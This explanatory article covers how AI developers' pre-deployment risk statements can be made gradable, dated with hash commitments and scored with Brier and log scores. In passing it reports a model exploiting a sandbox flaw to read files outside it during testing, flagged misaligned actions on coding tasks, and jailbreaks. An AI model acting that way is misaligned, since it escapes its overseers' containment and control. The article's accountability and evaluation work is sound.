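# Pre-deployment risk statements for AI releases and how they can be graded against later incidents

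## What is a pre-deployment risk statement, and what makes it gradable?

Before an AI developer releases a new model, it usually publishes an account of the harm the model could do, how likely that harm is, and what would prevent it. A pre-deployment risk statement is a single claim about any of these, for example that the model could not break into a well-defended network during testing, or that the risk of its helping somebody build a weapon is low. Outside assessors make risk statements too. Grading a statement means comparing it with what happened after release, using a rule set in advance. Weather forecasters have graded their forecasts this way for generations, but AI developers have only begun to, and much of the difficulty is in how the statements are worded.

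The large developers put most of their risk statements in system cards, which *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes as technical reports on how companies develop, evaluate and deploy their AI systems. A card comes out with the model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Smaller developers write a shorter document, the model card, which rarely contains gradable statements. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 model cards as they stood in July 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 14% mentioned risks at all, and 96% of those repeated text from a pool of 2,672 cards, so even the cards that mention risks rarely make a forecast about their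 particular model.

System cards build on company safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protection each level of danger requires. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, whose highest level is Critical, followed by High. Anthropic also publishes a broader document every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is the first under the current version of its policy and covers all the company's activities, including models that only its own staff can use.

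After release, a risk statement can be graded against the record of incidents and near misses. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have caused harm but did not. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which testers run a model, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the episode as low severity. If nobody came to harm, it was a near miss. Some lists put different kinds of events in one category. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor whose entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) lists a model's launch under "incident or hazard" because the model can hack. Grading risk statements by the number of entries would therefore treat the release of a model as evidence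 against it.

### The kinds of risk statement

Developers make at least six kinds of claim, which differ a good deal in how much a later event can tell against them.

A threshold claim places a model above or below a line in the company's own framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the company's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High for cybersecurity and below Critical. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. These claims concern ability, so a year without incidents proves little, because the model may have an ability that nobody used. But one well-documented demonstration of an ability would refute a claim that the model lacks it. A weaker kind of statement says only that the company cannot rule out a capability.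 In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said this about critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. It is hard to think of a later event that would contradict such a statement. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) made a definite claim that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction.

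A capability claim reports what a model could or could not do in testing. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol and a cheaper related model were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". Read strictly, both sentences describe the past, so nothing users do later can make them false. They become forecasts only if the developer adds that the model will not do these things in real-world use within a stated period, as most readers will assume anyway.

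Other statements compare the new model with an earlier one. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for serious misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what its users or developers intend. An advantage of comparison is that a flaw in the measuring tool that affects both models alike cancels out of the ratio. But the ratio doesn't give the absolute rate, and half of an unknown rate could be harmless or alarming. Checking the ratio after release also requires monitoring both models as they do similar work for similar users, which is hard to arrange once most people have moved to the new one.

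A rate forecast predicts how often something will happen per unit of use. Of all the kinds of risk statement, it comes closest to being gradable as written. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. It got this figure from a deployment simulation, in which it replayed past user conversations, had the unreleased model write the last reply, and counted the violations.

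Some risk statements are about a model's safeguards. OpenAI stated that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. A count of blocked requests doesn't show how much harmful activity got through, or how much of the blocked activity was harmless. Anthropic made a clearer claim about Opus 5.5, writing that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. If the claim were restated as a forecast that no critical-severity jailbreak would be found in the next six months, a single confirmed case would prove it wrong.

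The remaining kind of risk statement gives a probability of serious harm. The Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). This is one person's estimate about AI in general, so it cannot be tied to any particular release. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also leaves out the ten-year time frame. Without a deadline, no one could ever say that the event had failed to happen.

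### What a gradable statement contains

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, already stresses comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones. To make that comparison for an AI release, seven things must be written down before the release: an event, an amount of exposure, a time window, a probability or rate, the conditions, the source of evidence, and a judge.

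The event has to be something an observer could see happen. One of the scenarios in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* is sabotage, in which a model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the chance of a later catastrophe. Anthropic gives a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example of the size it has in mind. An observer can't see a probability increase directly, so a grader would have to rely on visible steps along the way, such as a proven case of a model planting a hidden flaw in code.

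Exposure is the amount of use over which incidents are counted, measured in conversations, users or months, for example. At 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns, a million turns should produce 86 violations and a billion turns 86,000, so a raw total of complaints can't be checked against the forecast without knowing the number of turns. The statement also needs a time window, because without one a forecaster who predicted harm can always say it is still to come. A probability suits an event that happens at most once and a rate suits one that recurs, and either is better with a range around it.

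Developers leave many of the conditions on their risk statements unstated, and readers tend to assume the statements apply broadly. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Fable is open to the general public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to vetted users. A statement about biological misuse could therefore hold for one and fail for the other. OpenAI's harassment figure came from text-only ChatGPT conversations of users who let the company use their data, so it is strictly a forecast about conversations of that kind. Use inside the company is also a separate case, because staff may give a model access that no customer has. A forecast that applies only under stated conditions is a conditional forecast, and it can't be graded if those conditions no longer hold.

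A statement's resolution rule specifies in writing what evidence will decide whether the statement came true and who will judge it. Changing the measurement method can make that judgment impractical. OpenAI also published simulated rates for GPT-5.5, but by the time it had real usage data, it had changed its simulation so much that it called a fair check of the old estimates infeasible. It promised to prioritize such checks in future cards. A resolution rule requiring OpenAI to freeze the old method, or keep a copy running, would have preserved the comparison.

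Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) ask in *EvalCards* that evaluation reports name the outside evaluator, link to the assessment of the exact model version, and explain how anyone can challenge a claim, who will answer and by when. Naming the evaluator does not ensure its independence. Ziosi and colleagues describe supposedly external audits in which the developer picks and pays the assessor and may be able to veto bad results. The nonprofit evaluator METR disclosed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants to narrow that right in future. A veto would be a serious defect in grading, because the grader may have to announce that its client was wrong.

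### Why "low" cannot be graded

Many risk statements describe likelihood in words when they should use numbers. American intelligence analysts encountered the problem with this in 1951, when they wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

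Defining probability words in a glossary has a limited effect on how readers interpret them. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, assigns a range of percentages to each of its probability words. The psychologists Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked volunteers to interpret sentences from the panel's reports, and the volunteers' readings departed from the official ranges even when they could consult the guidelines. The psychologists proposed putting numbers next to the words.

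In AI, the evidence behind a risk statement can be vague too. In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 0.1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 40%. METR objected that the answers left the risk anywhere between 0% and 50%, and suggested adding "very unlikely", with a ceiling of 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

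Labels can also change without showing outsiders how much the estimated risk has changed. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing the description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Until then, the document gave both labels for the same risk, and no event could have shown which was the mistake. By September, the company had raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. It is a good sign that the company revised its view when the evidence changed, but a reader cannot tell from the labels whether the estimate doubled or grew a hundredfold.

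This difficulty grows when one verbal estimate of likelihood rests on others. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" on four other claims, two worded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Whether those four claims support "very unlikely" depends on the probabilities the words stand for and on how much the four lines of evidence overlap.

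Ziosi and colleagues warn that quantitative scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to estimate clearly in any form. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer either describe a risk as "moderate" or give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. The worry about precision seems right for a single figure like 3%, but it applies less to a range. A developer that writes "between 0.1% and 5%" admits how little it knows but still makes a claim that a run of bad outcomes across many releases could discredit. "Low" commits it to much less. If "low" means one in a thousand, twenty releases should cause an average of 0.02 disasters; if it means one in twenty, they should cause an average of one. A developer could therefore defend the word whether twenty releases led to no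 disasters or to one.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release an assistant that can edit files on a user's computer, and the draft system card reads: "The risk that the assistant deletes user data is low." This example is hypothetical, but the danger is real enough that OpenAI tests whether its models can complete a task without overwriting a user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 when scored only on avoiding overwrites. Such scores compare models under test conditions but don't show how often data loss would happen in ordinary use. A gradable version of the system card's sentence might read as follows.

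> From 1 March to 31 August 2027, in about 4 of every 100,000 sessions, the assistant will delete or overwrite a file without the user's permission, and the user will be unable to recover it within 24 hours. We are 90% confident that the rate will be between 2 and 8 per 100,000. The forecast covers paying customers' sessions in which the assistant can write to the disk and must ask before deleting anything. An outside auditor, named below, will draw one million of these sessions at random, judge each case from the logs and customers' complaints, and publish the result by 31 October. If fewer than 500,000 sessions qualify, the auditor will give no grade.

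Now let the six months pass. In one possible world the auditor finds 45 deletions in the million sessions, or 4.5 per 100,000. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate is probably somewhere between 3.3 and 6.0, comfortably inside the range, and the forecast holds. It still holds if one of the 45 files contained a small firm's entire accounts and the story made the newspapers. Risk in the usual sense combines how likely a harm is with how bad it is, and this forecast covered only frequency. A second statement, giving a probability that any customer would lose more than, say, €1 million, would have covered the rest. (A single result inside a 90% range does not show that 90% was the right level of confidence, either. For that one needs many forecasts and a scoring formula.)

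Suppose instead that the auditor finds 190 deletions, or 19 per 100,000 sessions. The forecast fails, and the actual rate is nearly five times its central figure. The developer may well point out, correctly, that more than 99.9% of sessions went without a loss. That would have been a defence under the original sentence, since many people would call 19 in 100,000 low.

In the third case, customers complain in April about the constant requests for permission, and the developer lets the assistant delete files without asking. Many more files are lost. The auditor can find only 150,000 sessions from before the change, with 5 deletions among them. That rate, 3.3 per 100,000, looks like a success, but with so few deletions the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 1 to nearly 8. Under the rule, the forecast gets no grade. The auditor should publish that fact as prominently as a pass or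 a fail, because otherwise a developer could escape an embarrassing result by changing the product halfway through. No forecast applied to the customers who lost files after April. A developer that thought it might drop the permission step should have issued a second forecast for the assistant without it.

### Grading the forecast and judging the release

None of these results settles whether the developer should have released the assistant. Safety standards, as Ziosi and colleagues describe them, separate risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which compares that estimate with criteria for what is acceptable. Anthropic does both in its February *Risk Report*. It rates the risks in its main scenarios as low or very low, then adds that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Incident records are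 evidence about the ratings, but they are not enough to settle the second claim, which also depends on the benefits, on what would have happened otherwise, and on how one weighs a gain to some people against a danger to others.

An accurate forecast therefore doesn't justify a release. If the developer in the example had predicted 400 lost files per 100,000 sessions, shipped the assistant without any backup, and got 400, its forecast would earn full marks, but the release would still be indefensible. Results also depend partly on luck, so they can't show on their own whether releasing was a sound decision. A release with a 1% chance of a serious outage, large benefits and a tested recovery plan is not a mistake just because the outage happens. Releasing a system with a 30% chance of leaking every customer's records is reckless, even though there will be no leak 70% of the time.

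Judging the release decision requires looking at what the developer knew at the time, what it could have found out with reasonable effort, what alternatives it had, and what limits it had set itself. The grade on the forecast is part of that evidence. Suppose the developer had written in advance that it would not release the assistant if the rate was above 10 per 100,000. A result of 19 then means that it released a product its own rule would have ruled out, had it known the true rate. Whether that was negligence or bad luck depends on how it arrived at its forecast of 4.

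The reasoning behind a risk statement can be inadequate even when its conclusion is correct. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish that claim. METR relied partly on its own tests and partly on the fact that the model had by then been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any risky field of science. A grader who had only the incident record would have marked the statement correct without noticing that the report's evidence was inadequate.

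## How can a statement be dated so that it cannot be changed later?

A developer that forecast 4 lost files per 100,000 sessions and then observed 19 has a motive to produce a different forecast and call it the original. To rule this out, a grader needs proof that the text is unaltered and existed before anyone knew the outcome. Publishing the statement makes this fairly easy, because other people can keep copies. If the developer wants to keep the text secret for a time, it needs to publish a commitment, which is a code that ties the developer to the exact text without revealing it.

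### How a hash commitment works

The cryptography paper *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment* compares a commitment to a locked box. The sender locks a message in the box and gives it to the receiver, who cannot read the message without the key. The sender can no longer change the message because the receiver has the box.

To make a digital version of the box, a developer can use a hash function, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a short code called its hash. The same text always produces the same hash, while changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts that share a hash. The developer then takes four steps, and the public takes the fifth:

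1. Write the statement in its final form, resolution rule included.
2. Generate a long random string and put it in front of the statement.
3. Hash the two together and publish the hash, keeping the string and the statement secret.
4. On the opening date, publish the string and the statement.
5. Anyone can now hash them again and compare the result with the hash from step 3. If the two match, the statement is the original.

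In symbols, the published code is C = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function, r is the random string, m is the statement, and ‖ means "followed by".

Without the random string, an outsider could often work out the sealed text by guessing. If the developer hashed only the words "risk: low", anyone could hash "risk: very low", "risk: low", "risk: moderate" and so on until one matched. Even a longer text can be guessed if the outsider knows the standard wording of the developer's forecasts and lacks only three whole numbers between 1 and 100, because a laptop can test all million combinations in about a second. *Komitments*, a message on a cryptography mailing list, uses the sentence "Konrad is an enemy agent" to illustrate the problem and solves it by adding 128 random bits. The outsider would then have to guess those bits too, and trying all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 combinations at a trillion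 guesses a second would take about 10^19 years.

A commitment is hiding if people who see only the hash can learn nothing from it about the text. It is binding if the developer cannot find two different statements, each with its own random string, that give the same hash. Binding depends partly on the format. If the rules don't fix the length of the random string, a developer who committed to "no more than 4 deletions" could later claim that "no" was the end of the random string and that the statement was "more than 4 deletions", and the hash would still match. Fixing the length at, say, 32 characters prevents this.

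Anthropic already uses hash commitments for security flaws that its models discover in other people's software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of documents about such flaws because more than 99% of those the model had found were still unpatched. They say a hash prevents later changes to the text for much the same reason that it keeps the text secret, which is that working back from a hash to its text is difficult. Preventing changes also requires that two texts with the same hash be hard to find, because a dishonest developer could otherwise prepare such a pair before publishing anything. Their hash function, a 224-bit version of SHA-3, meets this requirement too, since finding a pair would take about 2^112 attempts.

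In May 2026, Anthropic opened a public ledger of these commitments. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields that go into each hash and specifies their order and spacing, so that a checker can hash exactly the same file. The fields do not include a random string. This omission probably does little harm, because nobody is likely to guess a technical report word for word, but a one-line forecast hashed the same way would be easy to guess.

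### Proving the date

A hash on the developer's own website is weak evidence of when the developer made it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a ledger of hashes and warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. A gap of a few weeks hardly matters for a software flaw, but the outcome of a forecast could occur within that gap, so someone other than the developer has to confirm the forecast's date.

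One option is a timestamping authority, a service that signs hashes. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) describe the usual procedure, RFC 3161, in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. The developer sends the authority only a hash of the statement. The authority adds the time, signs both with a secret key, and sends back the signed token. Users have to trust the authority's clock and its protection of the key. A thief with the key could issue backdated tokens, which would make every token signed with it suspect. One safeguard Adams and colleagues suggest is getting tokens from two authorities. Keys also have a limited lifetime, so a developer that wants to prove a date many years later should have the token itself stamped again. The token doesn't identify who requested it, so the developer must also publish the hash under its own name.

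Another option is a public log that its operator can add to but not rewrite. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. The log uses a Merkle tree, which reduces all the entries to a single hash, called the root, that changes if any entry is changed. The operator computes the root by hashing every entry, then repeatedly hashing the results together in pairs until one hash remains.

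The tree lets a reader check one entry without downloading the rest. To check the fourth entry in a log of seven, a reader needs three hashes from the operator: the hash of the third entry, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last three. The reader combines these with the hash of the fourth entry, and the result should match the published root. For a log the size of Anthropic's ledger, 13 hashes would be enough. A similar proof, with at most 14 hashes, shows that an old version of the log is the beginning of the current one. If the operator deletes or rewrites an entry, anyone who kept an earlier root can detect it. However, a dishonest operator could show different logs to different readers, so Laurie and colleagues say that users must still treat the log as a trusted third party. Readers can reduce this risk by comparing the roots they received.

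A developer can also write the statement's hash into a blockchain, such as Bitcoin's shared ledger, which thousands of computers store. A forger would have to redo the computation behind every later block to backdate an entry. Users don't have to trust any single organisation, but they must trust that no group controls most of the network's computing power and that the chain will survive. Block times can be off by an hour or two, which doesn't matter for a forecast covering six months.

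Scientists more often use preregistration, filing their predictions and method of analysis with a registry before they see the results. The registry dates and freezes the filing, and keeps the old version if the authors amend it. Preregistration suits risk forecasts well because the filing fixes what the authors will count, over which period and with which formula, and so contains most of a resolution rule. Users must trust the registry's records and the authors' account of what they had seen when they filed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that OpenAI's researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and amended them after it but before looking at the outcomes. The registry can confirm the dates of both filings, but not whether the researchers had seen the outcomes by then.

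For public statements, a web archive may be enough, provided that somebody saved the page before it changed. The archive keeps dated copies of pages, so users need to trust only the archive. Other public records sometimes preserve a statement by accident. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a 23 May post to a security mailing list, quoted the newly opened dashboard page, including its count of 1,596 disclosed flaws in 281 projects. By November the live page showed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, but the list's archive still has the May figures.

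Finally, the developer can deposit the full text with a regulator in confidence, or rely on a filing that the law already requires. Unlike a timestamping service, a regulator can read the text and reject a forecast that is empty or too vague to grade. The public has to trust that the regulator will keep the text safe, record the date correctly, and be willing and legally able to release the text later. The developer can also publish a hash of the text to protect itself against a later accusation that the regulator's copy is not the original.

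### When a sealed statement is better than a public one

Most risk statements should be public from the start. Sealing makes sense when the text would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, such as the number of people using an unreleased product. One flaw that Carlini and colleagues sealed was in a virtual machine monitor, the software cloud companies use to keep customers' programs apart. The flaw had no fix yet, so they published a hash beginning b63304b2 without naming the program. A forecast that a model will help users carry out a particular attack could also be useful to attackers if published.

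While a forecast is secret, however, outsiders cannot point out a badly worded resolution rule in time to fix it, and the people the forecast concerns cannot prepare for the harm. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a sealed file contains a forecast at all. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that theirs could be empty. If the developer loses the random string or the exact file, nobody can open the commitment.

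Often only a small part of a statement is sensitive. The developer of the file-editing assistant could publish the event, rate, dates and judge, and seal only a description of the commands most likely to cause a deletion. An auditor could then grade the forecast even if the sealed part were never opened. If several parts are sensitive, the developer should hash each one separately with its own random string, so that it can open one without exposing the others.

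### Sealing ten forecasts and revealing the best

The main way to abuse commitments is to make too many of them. Suppose the developer of the assistant does not know how often it will delete files, so the developer seals ten forecasts: fewer than 1 deletion per 100,000 sessions, 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and so on up to "9 or more". The auditor later finds a rate of 4.5. The developer opens the forecast of 4 to 5, does not mention the other nine, and announces that it predicted the rate months ago. The hash matches and the timestamp is authentic, but the developer would have had a correct forecast to show whatever the auditor found.

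The trick works even if the forecasts don't cover every possibility. If a developer seals ten independent guesses, each with a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 89%. The trick also works for longer lists of predictions. Ten yes-or-no questions have only 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a developer that seals them all is certain to have sealed the correct one. A computer can produce the hashes in a fraction of a second.

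The remedy is for the developer to name one numbered register before release and accept that forecasts sealed anywhere else will not count. Each entry gets the next number and a public label with the model, the question and an opening date. The developer must open every entry by its date, and any entry left sealed gets the worst possible grade, so hiding a forecast is never better than revealing it. Keeping the register in a public log would stop anyone from removing an entry unnoticed. If publishing an entry would still be dangerous on its opening date, an auditor or regulator could read it in private and publish only the grade.

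Under these rules, readers would see on the first day that the developer had made ten entries about one question, and on the opening date they would see the nine failures alongside the success. A developer may still have good reasons to make several entries, such as separate conditional forecasts or a revised forecast in the third month. The grader can apply each forecast to the conditions or period it covers.

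Anthropic's ledger has some of these features. The company never removes a hash, and it keeps withdrawn entries on the list. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, the public sees only the hash and the date. That is reasonable for software flaws, where the company has found many duplicates. In a register of forecasts, the same rule would let a developer withdraw its nine failed forecasts without ever revealing them. A forecast register should therefore require the developer to reveal withdrawn entries too.

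The ledger also shows why the opening date should be a fixed calendar date. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the affected party, but readers of their post could not see when that period began. Nearly three weeks after the ledger launched, Garrity reported in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day disclosure window without being revealed and that 168 more were due in the following 30 days. He also found it hard to tell exactly what the policy required, because it combined the 90 days with a 45-day wait after a patch, possible 14-day extensions and broader exceptions. Some of those delays may have been justified because publishing an unpatched flaw can do harm, but that reason will seldom apply to a risk forecast.

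### System cards that change after release

Developers often edit public system cards after a model is released. These edits are usually good because they correct mistakes, but a grader has to know what the card said on the day of release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and its change log has six entries from that month. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same day, it removed a plot from a section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. The log entry does not include the old or new scores.

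The wording added on 9 September matters most for grading. If Astra had failed in an unexpected setting on 5 September, someone reading the later card might think OpenAI had given the full warning at release. The grader should judge that failure against the 3 September text.

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July and later added a passage about GPT-Red, a model it uses to attack its other models, under the words "Added August 3, 2026". A grader can therefore see which passage to leave out. Dated notes in the body of a document are easier to use than a log at the top, but they don't help with text that the developer has deleted.

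Later cards cannot supply results missing from earlier ones. OpenAI warns that when it compares a new model with older ones, it uses scores from recent versions of the older models, which may differ from the scores published at launch. A score for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Astra card may therefore come from a later version of Sol than the one OpenAI released in July.

A version history used for grading has to keep the full text of every version, including deleted plots and superseded numbers, with its publication time and a hash timestamped by an outside service. It should identify the exact model and safeguards that each figure describes. For every change, it should also record the reason and whether the developer had already seen relevant incident data. Correcting a misconfigured test is harmless if nobody knows the outcome yet, but if the correction comes a week after an accident, readers may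 suspect that the accident influenced it.

When an outside security firm revises its rating of a flaw's severity, Anthropic's ledger shows the new rating next to the sealed one. A mistaken advisory number also stays visible, with a line through it. When a developer changes a risk label, the system card could likewise show the old label beside the new one, with the date of the change.

The version in force at release should be graded over the whole forecast period. If the developer revises the forecast during that period, the revision is a new forecast for the remaining months and gets its own grade. If the developer corrects a slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, the grader should grade both the published and the corrected figures, because a grader cannot always tell a slip from a change of mind.

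### What a date cannot prove

A timestamp proves that a text existed by a certain moment, but not that its writers believed it. A company whose engineers privately expect 20 deletions per 100,000 sessions can still seal a forecast of 4 with a valid hash.

Dating a statement does not prove that it was complete. A developer might register careful forecasts about deleted files but none about leaked passwords, the danger that worried its staff most. A numbered register reveals entries that the developer fails to open, but not forecasts that it never entered. An outside body could narrow this gap by setting questions that every developer must answer before release.

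It is also hard to show that a forecast influenced the decision to release. The company may have set the launch date in May and sealed the forecast in June. Better evidence would be a timestamped approval document that cites the forecast's register number and hash and gives the rate above which the company would have held the product back. Even that would show only that the people who signed it had been given the forecast. Minutes, emails and testimony from those present would be needed to show whether they took it seriously.

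## How are risk forecasts scored?

Once a forecast is securely dated and its outcome is known, a grader needs a formula to give it a numerical score. Weather forecasters have argued about such formulas since the 1880s, partly because a bad one changes what people forecast. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) warned that forecasters may end up "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. AI developers have more reason to do this than meteorologists because they have products to sell.

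### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Brier's solution was to have forecasters state probabilities and to penalise the squared error. If p is the stated probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the modern form of his score for one forecast is

Brier score = (p − y)².

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his own scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.)

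The logarithmic score, or log score, depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If p is the forecast probability of an event, the score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. A perfect score is again 0, but there is no upper limit. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in a 1951 lecture, reprinted in *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), as a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately.

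Suppose the developer of the file-editing assistant also made four yes-or-no forecasts for its first six months.

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant leaks a customer's passwords | 0.05 | No | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Someone finds a critical-severity jailbreak | 0.20 | Yes | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| The developer has to switch off file editing for a day | 0.60 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.51 |
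| A customer loses more than €1 million | 0.01 | No | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Mean | | | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Most of the penalty comes from the jailbreak, which the developer thought unlikely. Forecasting 50% every time would have averaged 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the log score. The developer did a little better, but with only four forecasts, that could easily have been luck.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

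Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score. Both of the scores above are strictly proper.

Suppose the developer believes that the probability is q but states p. It expects the event to happen with probability q, so its expected Brier score is

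q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The developer has no control over the last term. The first is smallest, at zero, when p = q.

The expected log score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected penalty is lowest at p = q.

Other reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Suppose the grader used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square. If a developer believed a risk had probability q but announced p, its expected penalty would be q + p(1 − 2q), which increases with p whenever q is below 50%. A developer that believed a leak had a 5% chance would then do best by announcing 0%, as it would for every other risk it thought less likely than not.

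There are infinitely many proper scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that McCarthy described the whole family in 1956 for events with a finite number of possible outcomes. Different proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently, so the resolution rule should specify the score in advance.

### Why the choice matters for small risks

If one developer puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000, another puts it at 1 in 100, and the disaster happens, their Brier scores are about 1.00 and 0.98. The first developer rated the disaster a hundred times less likely, but its score is only 2% worse. On the log score, its penalty is twice as large, at 9.2 compared with 4.6.

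On average, the log score also distinguishes between small probabilities better than the Brier score does. If the true chance is 1 in 100, forecasting 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 makes the expected Brier score about 1% worse and the expected log score about 65% worse.

Gneiting and Raftery trace such differences to the decisions people base on forecasts. Suppose each reader takes a precaution if the forecast probability is above a personal threshold, which depends on the precaution's cost and the loss it could prevent. A proper score is in effect an average of the losses from wrong decisions over all thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. Our two forecasts lead to different decisions only for readers with thresholds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, a range that covers less than 1% of all thresholds. The log score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), so a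 threshold of 1 in 1,000 counts about 250 times as much as one of 50%. People who deal with catastrophic risks usually have low thresholds, which seems a good reason to prefer the log score for them.

It has a drawback, though. A developer that states a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, and no later success can make up for it. A resolution rule can prevent this by requiring every probability to be at least, say, one in a million. Even then, one surprise can dominate a long record. The penalty of 9.2 is as large as the total for about 900 harmless outcomes forecast at 1% each, and a good forecaster will occasionally be unlucky. (How many trials it takes to tell bad luck from a bad forecast is a separate problem, and a hard one for rare events.)

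### Calibration and resolution

A developer can't tell from its mean score what it is doing wrong. The meteorologist Allan Murphy made the Brier score more informative by splitting it into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973).

One part measures calibration, which meteorologists call reliability. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the events given a 20% probability happen. Another part measures resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate more likely events from less likely ones. The third, uncertainty, depends only on how often the events happen, so the forecaster can't affect it.

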